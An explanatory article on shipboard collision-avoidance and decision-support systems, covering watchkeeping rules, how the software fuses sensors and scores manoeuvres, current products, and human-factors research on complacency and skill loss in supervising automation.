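# Decision-support systems on ships: how watchkeeping becomes supervision, and what that means for safety

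## The watch at sea and the shift to supervision

A decision-support system on a ship is software that gathers information, assesses a situation or recommends an action, and leaves the decision to a person. Merchant ships have carried simple forms of it for decades, such as radar that calculates how close another vessel will pass and electronic charts that warn of shallow water ahead. Newer systems identify which of several vessels poses a risk of collision and propose a manoeuvre, and software in the engine room checks for early signs of a fault. Each of these tools does some of the observing and judging that officers used to do themselves. The officer's work is increasingly supervision, which means monitoring a system that does the task and stepping in when it errs or reaches its limits.

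How much this matters depends on what a watch consists of, and on how few people keep it.

### An ordinary night watch

A cargo ship is crossing an ocean at two in the morning in clear weather. Two people are on the bridge, the control room high up in the ship. One is the officer of the watch, the deck officer in charge of navigation for a set period, commonly four hours. The other is the look-out, usually a rating (a seafarer below officer rank). An autopilot steers. The master, who commands the ship, is asleep but within call. So is an engineer, because nobody is in the engine room.

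The STCW Code sets the duties of the two people on the bridge. It contains the standards for training, certification and watchkeeping maintained by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. *Watchkeeping Standards* (2013), published by the Australian regulator AMSA, reprints the text. The look-out must look and listen, and may have no other duty that could interfere with that. Steering counts as such a duty, so the person at the helm is not the look-out, except on small ships with a clear all-round view from the wheel. Besides other ships, the look-out must detect wrecks, debris and people in distress, few of which transmit a signal.

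The officer frequently checks the ship's position, course and speed against the plan, and takes compass bearings of approaching ships. If a ship draws nearer and its bearing stays the same, the two ships are on a collision course. With a very large ship, a tow or a vessel at close range, there can be a risk of collision even if the bearing changes noticeably. At least once a watch, the officer calculates the compass error and tests the autopilot by hand. The officer must call the master if visibility drops, traffic causes concern or an expected landmark fails to appear, but must not wait for the master if immediate action is needed.

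By day, the officer on watch may be the only look-out if this is safe beyond doubt, the officer has weighed weather, visibility, traffic and nearby dangers, and help can reach the bridge immediately. The British maritime regulator restated in a safety notice that ships must keep a separate, dedicated look-out throughout the hours of darkness and in restricted visibility (MCA, 2025). At night, a relieving officer may not take over until his or her eyes have adjusted to the dark.

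The same Code is far more permissive below deck. It defines an engineering watch as either a group of people or a period of responsibility, during which the engineer's physical presence in the machinery spaces "may or may not be required". When the engine room is empty, the duty engineer must be immediately available, and the officer of the watch checks the engine controls and alarms on the bridge. *Standards regarding watchkeeping*, the 2010 conference text of these provisions, requires compensatory rest for engineers whose rest is broken by call-outs. In effect, engineers have long worked as on-call supervisors. The Code has no such arrangement for the bridge, which must never be left unattended, and the officer must stay there until properly relieved.

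### Rule 5 and the instruments

Rule 5 of the COLREGs, the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, requires every vessel to keep a proper look-out at all times "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means". The means must suit the circumstances, and the purpose is a full appraisal of the situation and of the risk of collision. The shipowners' liability insurer Britannia P&I prints the one-sentence rule on a poster for crews, *Rule 5 Look-out* (2024).

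An officer who ignores a working radar is not using "all available means", so the rule extends to new instruments as they become available. But "as well as" means that officers must use these instruments in addition to sight and hearing, and the rule has no exception for ships with better sensors. The legal dispute discussed later includes whether a camera and a microphone could ever satisfy "sight and hearing".

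Four instruments do most of the work on a modern bridge.

Radar sends out radio pulses and displays the echoes. Its automatic plotting function tracks each echo and calculates the closest point of approach (CPA), which is the smallest distance the two ships will reach if neither changes course or speed. It also calculates the time until they reach that point (TCPA). Suppose two ships six nautical miles apart are heading straight for each other, each at 15 knots (nautical miles per hour). They close at 30 knots, so the TCPA is twelve minutes and the CPA is zero. The calculation is accurate only if both ships hold their course and speed, and it covers only what the radar has picked up. The STCW Code reminds officers that small or poor echoes may escape detection.

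Ships use the automatic identification system (AIS) to broadcast their identity, position, course and speed, which receivers on other ships show on the radar or chart display. AIS gives the name of the ship behind a radar echo, which helps when calling that ship by radio. It does not show ships that are not transmitting, and it shows a ship in the wrong place if the position transmitted is wrong.

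ECDIS, the electronic chart display, has replaced paper charts on most large ships. It shows the planned route, the depths and the ship's own position, which normally comes from satellite navigation. The ship's symbol looks the same on the screen when the satellite position is wrong, so the Code also requires the officer to check the position at intervals by independent means, such as bearings or radar ranges.

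The autopilot holds a heading, or on many ships a whole track, but the officer still decides where to steer. Even this simple device needs supervision, and its main hazard has long been known. The STCW Code describes it as "highly dangerous" to let a situation develop under automatic steering until an officer without assistance has to break off the look-out to take emergency action.

These instruments changed the job before anyone marketed systems that advise on avoiding collisions. In *Towards an understanding of the consequences of technology-driven decision support*, a doctoral thesis from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, Aylward (2022) describes a move from manual tasks, such as plotting positions on paper, towards planning and monitoring.

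### The bridge watch alarm

The bridge navigational watch alarm system (BNWAS) monitors the officer on watch. It is a timer that raises the alarm if the officer shows no sign of activity. IMO's *Performance Standards for a Bridge Navigational Watch Alarm System (BNWAS)* (2002) sets out the sequence. The master sets a dormant period of between three and twelve minutes. When it runs out, a light flashes on the bridge. If the officer does not respond, an alarm sounds on the bridge 15 seconds later, and another sounds 15 seconds after that in the cabin of the master or a back-up officer. If there is still no response, an alarm alerts other crew members 90 seconds later, or up to three minutes later on larger ships. The timer should run whenever the autopilot is on, unless the master has switched the timer off.

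This is a coarse safeguard. If an officer falls asleep just after resetting a twelve-minute timer, the master's alarm sounds twelve and a half minutes later, half a minute after the two ships in the radar example would have met. On the three-minute setting, it sounds after three and a half minutes, when the ships are about a mile and three quarters closer together. That leaves time to act, although somebody still has to wake up, reach the bridge and work out what is happening in the dark.

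A single button press or use of other bridge equipment resets the timer. The standard describes the system as one that "monitors the awareness" of the officer, but it detects only these actions. It cannot distinguish an officer who presses the button on time while reading a phone from one who is scanning the horizon. The MCA lists distraction by mobile phones and media devices among the causes of recent accidents, along with watch alarms that crews had muted or used wrongly. The agency advises setting alarms so that they support a proper look-out and do not replace it.

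### Four stages, and three steps towards automation

"Automation" is too broad a word for tools that do such different things. The human-factors paper *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a more useful division. Its framework for deciding which functions to automate, and how far, splits a task into gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. IMO has since used the same division in its *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, which defines a "control action" as these four stages.

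Applied to one encounter, with another ship's light appearing on the starboard (right-hand) side, the stages look like this:

| Stage | The officer alone | With software |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Sees the light and takes its bearing | Radar and AIS detect the ship and display it |
| Analysing | Takes more bearings, judges the risk and works out who must give way | The system calculates CPA and TCPA and identifies the give-way ship |
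| Deciding | Chooses to turn to starboard and pass behind the other ship | The system proposes a new course or speed |
| Acting | Orders the helm over or resets the autopilot | The system sends the new course to the autopilot |

Automation doesn't have to follow these stages in order, and a system can do a lot at one stage and nothing at the next. An autopilot, for example, acts but does not decide. Among the tools Aylward studied, a ship-to-ship route exchange gathered little information itself, because officers had to choose to share their routes, but it did more of the analysis by showing where two routes would cross. A collision-avoidance adviser did most of the information gathering and analysis and suggested manoeuvres, but left it entirely to the officer to act.

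For the officer on watch, the main practical difference between tools is what happens if he or she does nothing. If a tool only informs, as a CPA alarm does, the ship carries on as before, and the officer still has to work out what the alarm means and what to do about it. If a tool recommends an action, the ship also carries on as before, but the officer now has to judge an answer rather than find one. If a system acts unless stopped, the ship turns. Inaction then counts as consent, and the officer must find any flaw in the manoeuvre before it takes effect. Strictly speaking, such a system is no longer decision support, because it does not leave the decision to a person. However, it can use the same sensors and much the same calculations as a recommending tool, so what may be a small technical change greatly alters the officer's job.

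Even the alarm, the simplest of these systems, has a side effect. Once officers rely on it to sound when something is wrong, they also start to draw conclusions from its silence. But it may be silent because the sea is clear or because it has missed a fishing boat.

### Where the degrees of autonomy put decision support

Much writing about ship automation uses another scale, the four degrees of autonomy that IMO drew up in 2018 for a review of how its treaties would apply to autonomous ships. IMO's *Autonomous shipping* defines a degree-one ship as one with automated processes and decision support, and a crew on board to operate and control it. A degree-two ship is controlled remotely but has seafarers on board, while a degree-three ship is controlled remotely with nobody on board. At degree four, the ship's operating system makes the decisions itself.

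Decision support therefore sits at degree one, which covers a wide range of ships. Under the wording that IMO published in May 2018, some operations on such a ship "may be automated". The later version adds that they may at times be unsupervised, with seafarers on board ready to take control. A ship with an ordinary radar alarm fits that description, and so does one whose software steers around traffic while the officer does paperwork. The degree mostly records where the people are and gives almost no guidance on what a watchkeeper still does.

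People in the industry have objected on similar grounds. One Sea, an industry group, proposed six levels based on how much human attention a system needs, and argued against mixing that with the number of crew on board, gCaptain reported. Writing for a marine insurer, Crossley (2026) notes in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)* that IMO never meant the degrees as a classification for ships in service, and that the automation in degree one is already standard across the world fleet. Crossley advises owners of conventional ships who have to declare a degree of autonomy to answer "Not applicable". The MASS Code, adopted in May 2026 and voluntary for now, refers to modes of operation, and its preamble states that more automation does not by itself make a ship autonomous. The four stages are a better guide to the officer's work than the degrees, which are useful mainly for reading the older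 literature.

### What is left for the person

When software does the watching, what is left for the person, and can that person still do it?

Two risks make it hard to say what supervision means for safety. Automation complacency is checking a system too little because it is usually right. Skill loss is the decline of abilities that officers seldom use, and officers who train on highly automated ships may never fully acquire them. A complacent officer may not notice that the system has missed a vessel, while an officer out of practice may notice in time but handle the encounter badly. A system that rarely fails is safer on most nights, but it also gives the officer fewer reasons to check it and fewer chances to practise.

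Owners still have reasons to want smaller watches. Crew cost money, and night hours on the bridge leave fewer hours for maintenance, since anyone on watch duty must have at least ten hours' rest in every 24. Safety is also part of the argument for smaller watches. Aylward notes that the industry has tended to respond to accidents attributed to human error by adding automation, and advises caution about the usual figures, which put the share of accidents caused by people at 70 to 96 per cent and rest on rigid reporting categories.

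BIMCO (2026), a shipowners' association, estimated with the International Chamber of Shipping that the world fleet is short of 39,100 certified officers this year and will need another 113,735 by 2030, but has a surplus of 56,890 ratings. Software that replaces the look-out on the night watch described above reduces the need for ratings, who are already in surplus. To ease the shortage of officers, it would have to let the officer leave the bridge, which would require much more of the software.

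## How bridge decision support works and which tasks it changes

Collision-avoidance software turns sensor readings into a proposed course or speed. It detects other vessels, merges the readings from different sensors, estimates the risk, decides which collision-avoidance rule applies and compares possible manoeuvres. An error at an early step carries through to the advice, and the officer may see no sign of it.

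The steps are easiest to follow through a single encounter. A cargo ship ("own ship") is heading north at 15 knots on a clear night. Another ship, the target, is six nautical miles to the north-east (bearing 045°) and heading west at 12 knots. Their tracks cross a little over four miles ahead of own ship.

### From echo to track

Radar and AIS both pick up the target. On ships that also have a camera, software can recognise the vessel in the image.

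Each sensor has limits. An AIS position is accurate to about ten metres if the satellite signal is sound, according to *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026). Ship radars can separate two objects at the same range only if their bearings differ by at least 0.5 to 2.3 degrees, depending on the radar. One degree spans about 190 metres at six nautical miles, so two fishing boats side by side may appear as one echo. Ordinary cameras perform poorly in glare, haze, rain and darkness. Thermal cameras work at night, but they work less well in heavy rain, and a warm background can interfere.

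The software then has to establish whether these readings come from one ship or several. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *NavEYE*, describe a research system that does this by calculating a mismatch score, D, for every pairing of an AIS track with a radar track:

D² = (Δlatitude/σ₁)² + (Δlongitude/σ₂)² + (Δspeed/σ₃)² + (Δcourse/σ₄)²

Each Δ is the difference between the two tracks in one quantity, and each σ is the typical error in that quantity, so a discrepancy counts for less where the sensors are usually imprecise. If D is above a threshold, the software rules out the pairing. It then pairs the remaining tracks so that the total mismatch is as small as possible.

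Once the software has paired an AIS target with a radar target, it combines their positions. The error in an AIS position hardly depends on distance, whereas the radar's error grows with range, so NavEYE varies the weight it gives to each. A system with fixed weights relies too much on radar at long range and too little at short range. If one source drops out and the software simply switches to the other, the target's position, course and speed may jump on the screen even though the ship hasn't manoeuvred. NavEYE smooths the switch by blending in the earlier track for a while.

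Finally, the software matches the track to the vessel in the camera image by comparing bearing and distance. It can easily confuse two ships on nearly the same bearing, because distance estimates from a single camera are poor. A wrong match could label one ship with another's name, and an officer who then radioed to agree a manoeuvre would contact the wrong ship.

### How close, and how soon

Let r be the target's position relative to own ship and v its velocity relative to own ship, both split into east and north components. Then:

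TCPA = −(r·v)/|v|²

CPA = |r + v·TCPA|

In this encounter r is (4.24, 4.24) miles. The target's velocity is (−12, 0) knots and own ship's is (0, 15), so v is (−12, −15). r·v is about −114.6 and |v|² is 369, so TCPA is 0.31 hours, or 18.6 minutes. At that moment the target's relative position is (0.52, −0.41), which gives a CPA of 0.66 miles. The negative second coordinate means the target is then south of own ship, which has already crossed ahead of it.

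Whether a CPA of 0.66 miles counts as too close depends on the limits set in the software. The simple system in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) treats a ship as a threat if the range is closing, the CPA is below a set distance and the TCPA is positive but below a set time. With limits of one mile and 20 minutes, the system warns of the target now. If the officer shortens the time limit to 12 minutes, the warning comes more than six minutes later. If the distance limit is half a mile, there is no warning as long as both ships hold their course and speed.

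The result is also sensitive to small errors in the input, though the display may show a single figure to two decimal places. The CPA is 0.22 miles if the target is moving one metre per second (about two knots) faster than estimated, and 1.16 miles if it is moving that much slower.

### Which rule applies

When two power-driven vessels cross, Rule 15 of the COLREGs requires the vessel that has the other on its starboard side to keep out of the way and, if circumstances allow, avoid crossing ahead. Own ship has the target to starboard, so it is the give-way vessel, and its present course crosses ahead of the target. The target is the stand-on vessel and should hold its course and speed.

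An officer recognises this pattern from the other ship's lights and bearing, but software has to derive it from angles. In *Ship Collision Avoidance and COLREGS Compliance using Simulation-Based Control Behavior Selection*, Johansen, Perez and Cristofaro describe an influential design that classifies a nearby ship as crossing if the two courses differ by more than 68.5 degrees. The ship counts as head-on if the courses are within 22.5 degrees of opposite and it lies nearly ahead. In the example, the courses differ by 90 degrees and the other ship is to starboard, so Rule 15 applies.

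The COLREGs give no figure for "nearly ahead", so designers choose one. *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (2026) uses five degrees either side of the bow and notes that earlier studies used 15. One system may therefore treat a ship approaching from ten degrees off the bow as head-on, in which case both ships should turn to starboard, while another treats it as crossing, in which case one of them should hold its course.

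Designers also choose the distance at which the rules start to apply. In the simulations by Johansen and colleagues, own ship turned to starboard for an oncoming vessel inside that distance, as Rule 14 requires. When the vessel was outside it, own ship turned to port, because that path was closer to its route and avoided a grounding hazard. An officer who did not know the setting could be baffled by the turn to port.

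### Scoring the possible manoeuvres

The same two formulas can be used to compare own ship's possible actions. The figures below assume that the target keeps its course and speed, and that each change by own ship takes effect at once, which makes a large ship seem more responsive than it is.

| Own ship's action | CPA (miles) | TCPA (minutes) | Passes the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps course and speed | 0.66 | 18.6 | Ahead |
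| Turns 15° to starboard | 0.27 | 16.7 | Astern |
| Turns 30° to starboard | 1.18 | 15.1 | Astern |
| Turns 45° to starboard | 2.04 | 13.6 | Astern |
| Turns 15° to port | 1.63 | 20.9 | Ahead |
| Halves its speed | 1.35 | 24.8 | Astern |

A small turn to starboard is worse than no turn, because own ship then passes close behind the target instead of some way ahead of it. The port turn gives more room than the 30-degree starboard turn with half the course change. However, it keeps own ship crossing ahead of the target, which Rule 15 discourages, so a planner that considered only distance would choose badly.

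Johansen and colleagues' method, simulation-based model predictive control, combines distance with other considerations. The planner simulates a fixed set of manoeuvres, gives each a penalty score and selects the one with the lowest. Their minimum set has 52 manoeuvres, which combine 13 course changes, from 90 degrees to port to 90 degrees to starboard, with four engine settings, from normal speed to full reverse. The simulation can include the ship's handling, the wind and the current. The planner repeats this every five seconds with fresh data.

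Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, use a version of this planner with seven costs:

total cost = collision risk + rule compliance + transition + course deviation + speed deviation + course change + speed change

The original design calculates collision risk for each predicted moment as follows, with its typical settings:

collision risk = K × |v|² × (1/t) × (d_safe/d)⁴

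Here d is the distance between the ships at that moment, t is the time until then, and K is a weight that can depend on the type of vessel. The risk counts as zero if d is greater than the chosen safe distance, d_safe. Halving the distance multiplies the risk by 16, and a danger five minutes away counts twice as much as the same danger ten minutes away. Because of the |v|² factor, a fast collision counts more than a slow one. With a safe distance of one mile, and considering distance alone, the 15-degree starboard turn scores about 34 times higher for risk than keeping the present course, while the 30-degree turn scores zero.

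Rule compliance adds a penalty for manoeuvres that break the rule selected earlier, such as crossing ahead of the target. The transition cost makes the planner less likely to change how it passes a ship partway through the manoeuvre. The course and speed deviation costs grow as the ship departs from its plan, so the planner chooses a turn of 30 degrees to starboard over one of 45 when both are safe. The two "change" costs apply to any difference from the previous command. Without them, a planner that runs every five seconds could keep altering course over trivial differences, and watchkeepers on other ships would struggle to tell what manoeuvre the ship was making.

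The outcome depends on how these penalties are weighted. If the designer applies the rules only within 1.5 miles, the 15-degree port turn, with its CPA of 1.63 miles, incurs no rule penalty, and the system may choose it because it is the smaller turn. The original design counteracts this by penalizing port turns more than starboard ones, but somebody has to decide how much more. Johansen and colleagues call the choice of these settings critically important and say it has economic, ethical and legal aspects. They also found that tuning can take a long time because the settings affect one another.

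### What the officer sees and decides

Systems differ in what they output. The planner above produces a change of course and an engine setting. The test format in *Situation Output*, from the Norwegian classification society DNV, represents an avoidance route as a series of waypoints. A Japanese system described in MarineLink's *ClassNK Grants AIP for Maneuvering Assist System* (2023) offers up to two routes, each returning the ship to its original course line within an hour.

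Jose and colleagues built a display that overlays three tracks on a map: the proposed manoeuvre, the original route and one alternative. Dots show the other vessels' expected positions at successive moments, and a table lists the planned course and speed for each option. A short explanation beside each comparison gives the single criterion on which the proposal improves most, such as a larger closest point of approach (CPA). The supervisor either approves the manoeuvre or takes control of the ship. Four experienced officers who tried the display generally liked the explanations, though these added to their workload.

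An officer has limited time to approve a proposed manoeuvre, and the display may not make this obvious. In the worked example, the 30-degree turn gives a passing distance of 1.18 miles if own ship makes it immediately. A two-minute delay reduces that to less than a mile, and a six-minute delay reduces it to 0.60 miles. After twelve minutes, the same turn puts the ships on a collision course. A planner that recalculates every five seconds will have replaced the advice well before then, but an officer who looked away and then carried out the first proposal from memory would be in serious danger.

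### Where the software fails

Merging sensors does not help if all of them miss the same vessel. A small wooden fishing boat may have no AIS and return only a faint radar echo, which echoes from waves can hide. A camera might detect the boat at moderate range on a clear day, but probably not in thick fog. Rain can degrade ordinary cameras, thermal cameras and, to some extent, radar at the same time. Three sensors therefore offer less protection than they would if they failed independently, and that protection shrinks when the officer's own view is poorest.

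False satellite positions cause a different kind of error. Radar measures from own ship, so the closest point of approach calculated from a radar echo is correct even if own ship's satellite position is miles out. However, the AIS symbols will be in the wrong place relative to own ship, and the software may fail to match them to the echoes and show one ship as two. Any check for shallow water will use the wrong part of the chart. If the interference shifts both ships' positions by the same amount, AIS and radar will agree and only the positions on the chart will be wrong, so an officer can't rely on that agreement to confirm that the satellite position is correct.

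GPS interference is no longer rare. A Georgia Tech study of 367,000 ships found 22 hot spots for spoofing, the transmission of false satellite signals (RNTF, *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots*, 2026). Interference also occurs far from war zones. One night in January 2026, it affected seven ships approaching the port of Long Beach (Haley and Goward, *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping*, 2026).

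Encounters with several ships are also hard because the COLREGs assign roles to pairs of vessels and do not explicitly cover larger groups, as *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) points out. Own ship may have to hold its course for one vessel and turn for another at the same time. The original Johansen planner scores a manoeuvre by its single worst moment with any one ship, so passing uncomfortably close to three vessels can score the same as passing uncomfortably close to one.

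In its basic form, the planner also assumes that other ships will keep going straight. If one of them turns to follow the rules, a safe plan may become unsafe. In one simulation, a faster ship was overtaking own ship while another crossed from starboard, and the basic planner changed course repeatedly in a way the designers judged very unpredictable. When they included the possibility that the other ships might turn to starboard, own ship slowed down for a while and then made one clear turn. In another crossing simulation, they allowed for errors in the other ships' speed and bearing, and own ship stopped to let the traffic pass. That was safer, but owners will dislike a ship that often stops for traffic, and the stops may surprise the ships behind it.

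Some rules cannot be reduced to calculation. Rule 2 permits a departure from the other rules to avoid immediate danger, and Rule 17 requires the stand-on vessel to act if the give-way vessel has not done enough, but neither sets a numerical threshold. Seafarers also have a general duty of good seamanship, which covers matters like how much room to leave a fishing fleet. Johansen and colleagues left narrow channels and traffic separation schemes, the marked lanes in busy straits, to future work. Jose and colleagues tested their version on a model of a highly manoeuvrable eight-metre boat, in water without shoals and with perfect knowledge of where the other vessels were. The research prototypes therefore provide little evidence about handling a loaded tanker in a strait, which is a much harder problem.

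### What current products may do

Manufacturers' documents are advertising, so they are weak evidence of how well a product works. They are more useful for finding out what the product may do without the officer.

The Dutch supplier RH Marine sells a system that monitors the area around the ship and recommends course changes, as the company describes in *CAS*. The officer accepts the advice through a linked route pilot, which then carries it out. Drishtipatha, a more limited product from an Indian maker, went on sale in December 2026, initially for workboats and yachts. It uses radar to give alerts and rule-based advice but leaves steering and engines entirely to the crew, as its maker explains in The Maritime Executive's *Accurate Launches 'Wheelhouse Co-Navigator' to Test Autonomy from Bridge* (2026).

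The German manufacturer Anschütz has developed a system that spans two of the categories. It takes in radar, AIS and chart data, assesses encounters under Rules 12 to 18 among others, and recommends a manoeuvre. According to *Smart collision avoidance for ferries and passenger vessels*, a promotional article in Ferry Shipping News, it can also carry out the manoeuvre automatically "when authorised". The same system could therefore only advise on one watch and act on the next, and the relieving officer would need to know which it was set to do. Users can configure every relevant parameter, according to the company's slides, *From Proven Systems to Autonomous Shipping* (Weidner and Wenzel, 2025). The system is not yet on sale, but in the slides the company promises it by 2030 at the latest.

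Avikus, part of the South Korean shipbuilding group HD Hyundai, offers both kinds separately. According to Avikus' *Hyundai Intelligent Navigation Assistant System* (2025), HiNAS Navigation combines camera, radar and AIS data in one view and warns of collision risks. HiNAS Control connects to the autopilot, engine controls and ECDIS, and adjusts course and speed itself. The American classification society ABS (2025) also says it controls steering and engine speed automatically. Avikus reports more than 500 orders for HiNAS Control and a type approval from DNV.

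Avikus calls HiNAS Control a "Level 2" assistive system. According to the company's page *Autonomous navigation and collision avoidance*, a certified officer must stay on the bridge and can override the system at any time, and the system gives an alert three minutes before course changes. If that covers avoidance turns as well as planned ones, the officer has three minutes to notice the alert, understand the situation and intervene. The system is assistive in the legal sense, because the officer remains responsible, but in practice the ship turns unless somebody intervenes.

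According to Avikus' *Maritime autonomous pioneer*, HiNAS alerts the crew and returns manual control to them when the weather becomes too severe for its sensors. This is a sensible design, because the alternative is to steer on bad data. It also means that an officer who has been supervising in easy conditions has to take back the whole task when they become difficult.

### The officer's tasks, before and after

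The table compares an officer who has ordinary radar, AIS and ECDIS with one who also has a collision-avoidance system. How much of the officer's work the system removes depends on whether it only advises or also steers.

| Task | Without the system | With the system | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching radar echoes, AIS symbols and lights | Compares them by eye | The software links them | Mostly disappears, until a link looks wrong |
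| Finding a manoeuvre | Works out or tries several turns | The software compares dozens | Disappears in routine encounters |
| Carrying it out | Resets the autopilot or orders the helm over | Accepts the proposal, or lets the system steer | Shrinks or disappears |
| Keeping a look-out | Searches for vessels and hazards | Also checks that the system has detected them | Changes |
| Deciding who gives way | Applies the COLREGs | Checks the software's classification | Changes |
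| Following up the manoeuvre | Watches the other ship until it is clear | Also watches for revised advice | Changes |
| Checking inputs | Compares separate instruments | Looks for faults in a merged picture | New in part |
| Setting limits | Sets CPA and TCPA alarms | Also sets safe distances and other planning parameters | New in part |
| Judging advice | None | Accepts or refuses it in time | New |
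| Handling alerts | Answers instrument alarms | Also answers warnings, proposals and handovers | Grows |

Checking inputs becomes harder when software merges a vessel's AIS symbol and radar echo into a single symbol. On a traditional bridge, a gap between the two is a visible sign that something is wrong. Merging them reduces clutter but may also hide this gap. The officer can then detect the problem only by checking which sensors support each track, if the display still shows them.

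Officers who set limits in advance make part of the decision at a quieter time, often before the voyage or at the start of a watch. A wide safe distance produces early warnings and large turns, and in a busy strait it produces them constantly. A narrower one reduces the warnings but leaves less margin. An officer who takes over at midnight inherits the previous officer's settings, so they become part of the handover, which an officer's own sense of a safe distance never was.

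Judging advice can take nearly as much work as producing it. To be sure that a recommended turn of 30 degrees to starboard is right, the officer has to know what else is nearby, which rule applies and whether there is room to turn, just as they would to choose the turn alone. An officer who checks the advice fully therefore saves little work beyond the arithmetic. Most of the promised reduction in workload comes from checking less thoroughly, which is reasonable if the officer can tell which encounters need a full check.

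The table leaves out work that no manual lists. Kalevi Tervo, who develops autonomous ship technology at the equipment maker ABB, argues in MarineLink's *Tech Talk* (2026) that human look-outs not only report what they see but also use their initiative and pass on information that nobody asked for. Douglas Owen, a human-factors consultant who worked on a project with Tervo, adds that a look-out may step in when the officer is distracted. Tervo thinks an electronic look-out is most useful in good weather on the open sea, when little is changing and a tired or bored person is most likely to miss something.

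## What theory predicts when people supervise automation

The main theories about supervising automation predate all the products described above and come from work on chemical plants and cockpits, not ships. They predict that as automation takes over more of a task, people notice less and become less able to take the task back. Experiments broadly support this but provide little evidence about the size of the effect. The theories also leave open whether an officer and a system together do worse than the officer alone, which matters more to a shipowner.

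### The hardest tasks and the least practice

In *Ironies of Automation*, the classic statement of the problem, Bainbridge (1983) described designers who consider the operator unreliable and so automate everything they can. The operator is left with the tasks they could not work out how to automate, and must also check that the rest is working. These leftover tasks tend to be the difficult ones, and the operator gets little practice at them.

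Physical skills, especially timing, decline without use. An experienced plant operator can bring a process to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, but after a long period of only monitoring may overshoot and correct as a novice does. Knowledge also fades without frequent use, and people acquire it properly only by acting and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. If the same is true at sea, trials with today's experienced officers will make supervision look safer than it will be in twenty years.

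Taking over also requires an up-to-date picture of the situation. Manual operators in process plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An officer who has been on the bridge all along already has some of that picture, but may have only a few minutes to complete it when a system hands back control in worsening weather.

Checking the computer's decisions is no easier. Designers install it because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so no person can verify its decisions as it makes them. For example, if a planner compares 52 manoeuvres every five seconds, the officer can judge whether a turn of 30 degrees to starboard looks acceptable, but not whether the software has compared the options correctly.

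Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators so rarely have to intervene.

The paper is mostly argument, and its remedy depends on how fast the process changes. Manual intervention can work if the operator can leave the process alone for several minutes while working out what is wrong. An officer on the open sea often has that long. In the worked encounter above, the ships were more than 18 minutes from their closest point. In a busy strait the officer may not have that long, so the theory predicts much worse outcomes there.

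### Relying too much, and too little

A supervisor can also err by rejecting useful automation. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished the use of automation (choosing to switch it on or off) from misuse (relying on it too much) and disuse (neglecting it). They used a fourth term, abuse, for cases where designers and managers automate a function without considering how this affects the people who work with it.

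False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and they can be frequent even when the alarm is accurate. In an invented example, a ship has 1,000 encounters, five of them dangerous. The alarm sounds for all five, and also for 5 per cent of the 995 harmless ones, or about 50. Only one alarm in eleven is real. An officer who learns to ignore the alarm because it is usually false will also ignore the five real warnings.

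Misuse takes two forms that are easy to confuse. Automation complacency is checking the system too little. Automation bias is following the system's advice, or relying on the absence of an alert, over other available evidence. Suppose the software fails to detect a fishing boat. A complacent officer does not look out of the window and never sees the boat's light. A biased officer sees the light but decides it must be a star because nothing appears on the screen. Acting on bad advice, such as a recommended turn towards a plainly visible vessel, is also automation bias.

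In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey traced both problems to how people allocate attention. Complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete with monitoring, so an officer with paperwork to finish is at more risk than one with nothing else to do. They found both problems in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not cure complacency and that training or instructions do not prevent bias. If they are right, a standing order to "remain vigilant" will do little.

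Complacency is hard to measure fairly. It makes sense to check a reliable system less often than an unreliable one, so less checking does not by itself prove complacency. To show complacency, a researcher needs a standard for how much checking the situation called for, and few bridges have one.

The word also invites blame after an accident. *On Your Watch* (Lützhöft and Dekker, 2002) objects to explanations that fault officers for not trying hard enough. It examines the 1995 grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose satellite receiver had lost its signal and begun estimating positions. The officers checked the receiver when they plotted their position, but they were looking for a position and missed the two small codes that indicated the change. Lützhöft and Dekker argue that information available on a bridge is not necessarily observable, because noticing it may depend on already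 suspecting a fault.

### Out of the loop

People steering by hand get constant feedback about the ship and the sea from the effects of their actions, and they get much less of it when they watch a machine steer. Human-factors researchers call this being "out of the loop", and its main harm is a loss of situation awareness. Situation awareness means perceiving what is around the ship, understanding what it means and foreseeing what comes next.

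Mica Endsley attributes the loss to poor displays, lapses of vigilance, complacency and reduced mental engagement. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Endsley (2023) restates an "automation conundrum": the more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its supervisors are to be aware of critical information and able to take over. Improving the software therefore does not remove the problem, because supervisors need to take over less often but find it harder when they do.

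People judge their own situation awareness badly, so they can't reliably compensate by paying closer attention when they feel unsure. Endsley cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies that found a very poor correlation between how aware people thought they were and how they tested. In a survey of Tesla drivers, 46 per cent believed Autopilot improved their situation awareness, while 45 per cent reported becoming more complacent. An officer's statement that a new system "gives me a better overview" is therefore weak evidence that it does.

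Systems with several modes are also harder to supervise, because the supervisor must know what the automation is doing now and what it will do next. Lützhöft and Dekker say an unpleasant surprise is likely when the automation acts without a new command, its users only partly understand how it works, and it gives them weak feedback about what it is doing. A collision-avoidance system that can either advise or steer, depending on a setting, could easily meet all three conditions on the first night after a crew change.

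### Long quiet hours

A four-hour watch at sea is often uneventful, which makes it hard to stay attentive. Bainbridge, citing experiments that the psychologist Norman Mackworth published in 1950, writes that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens.

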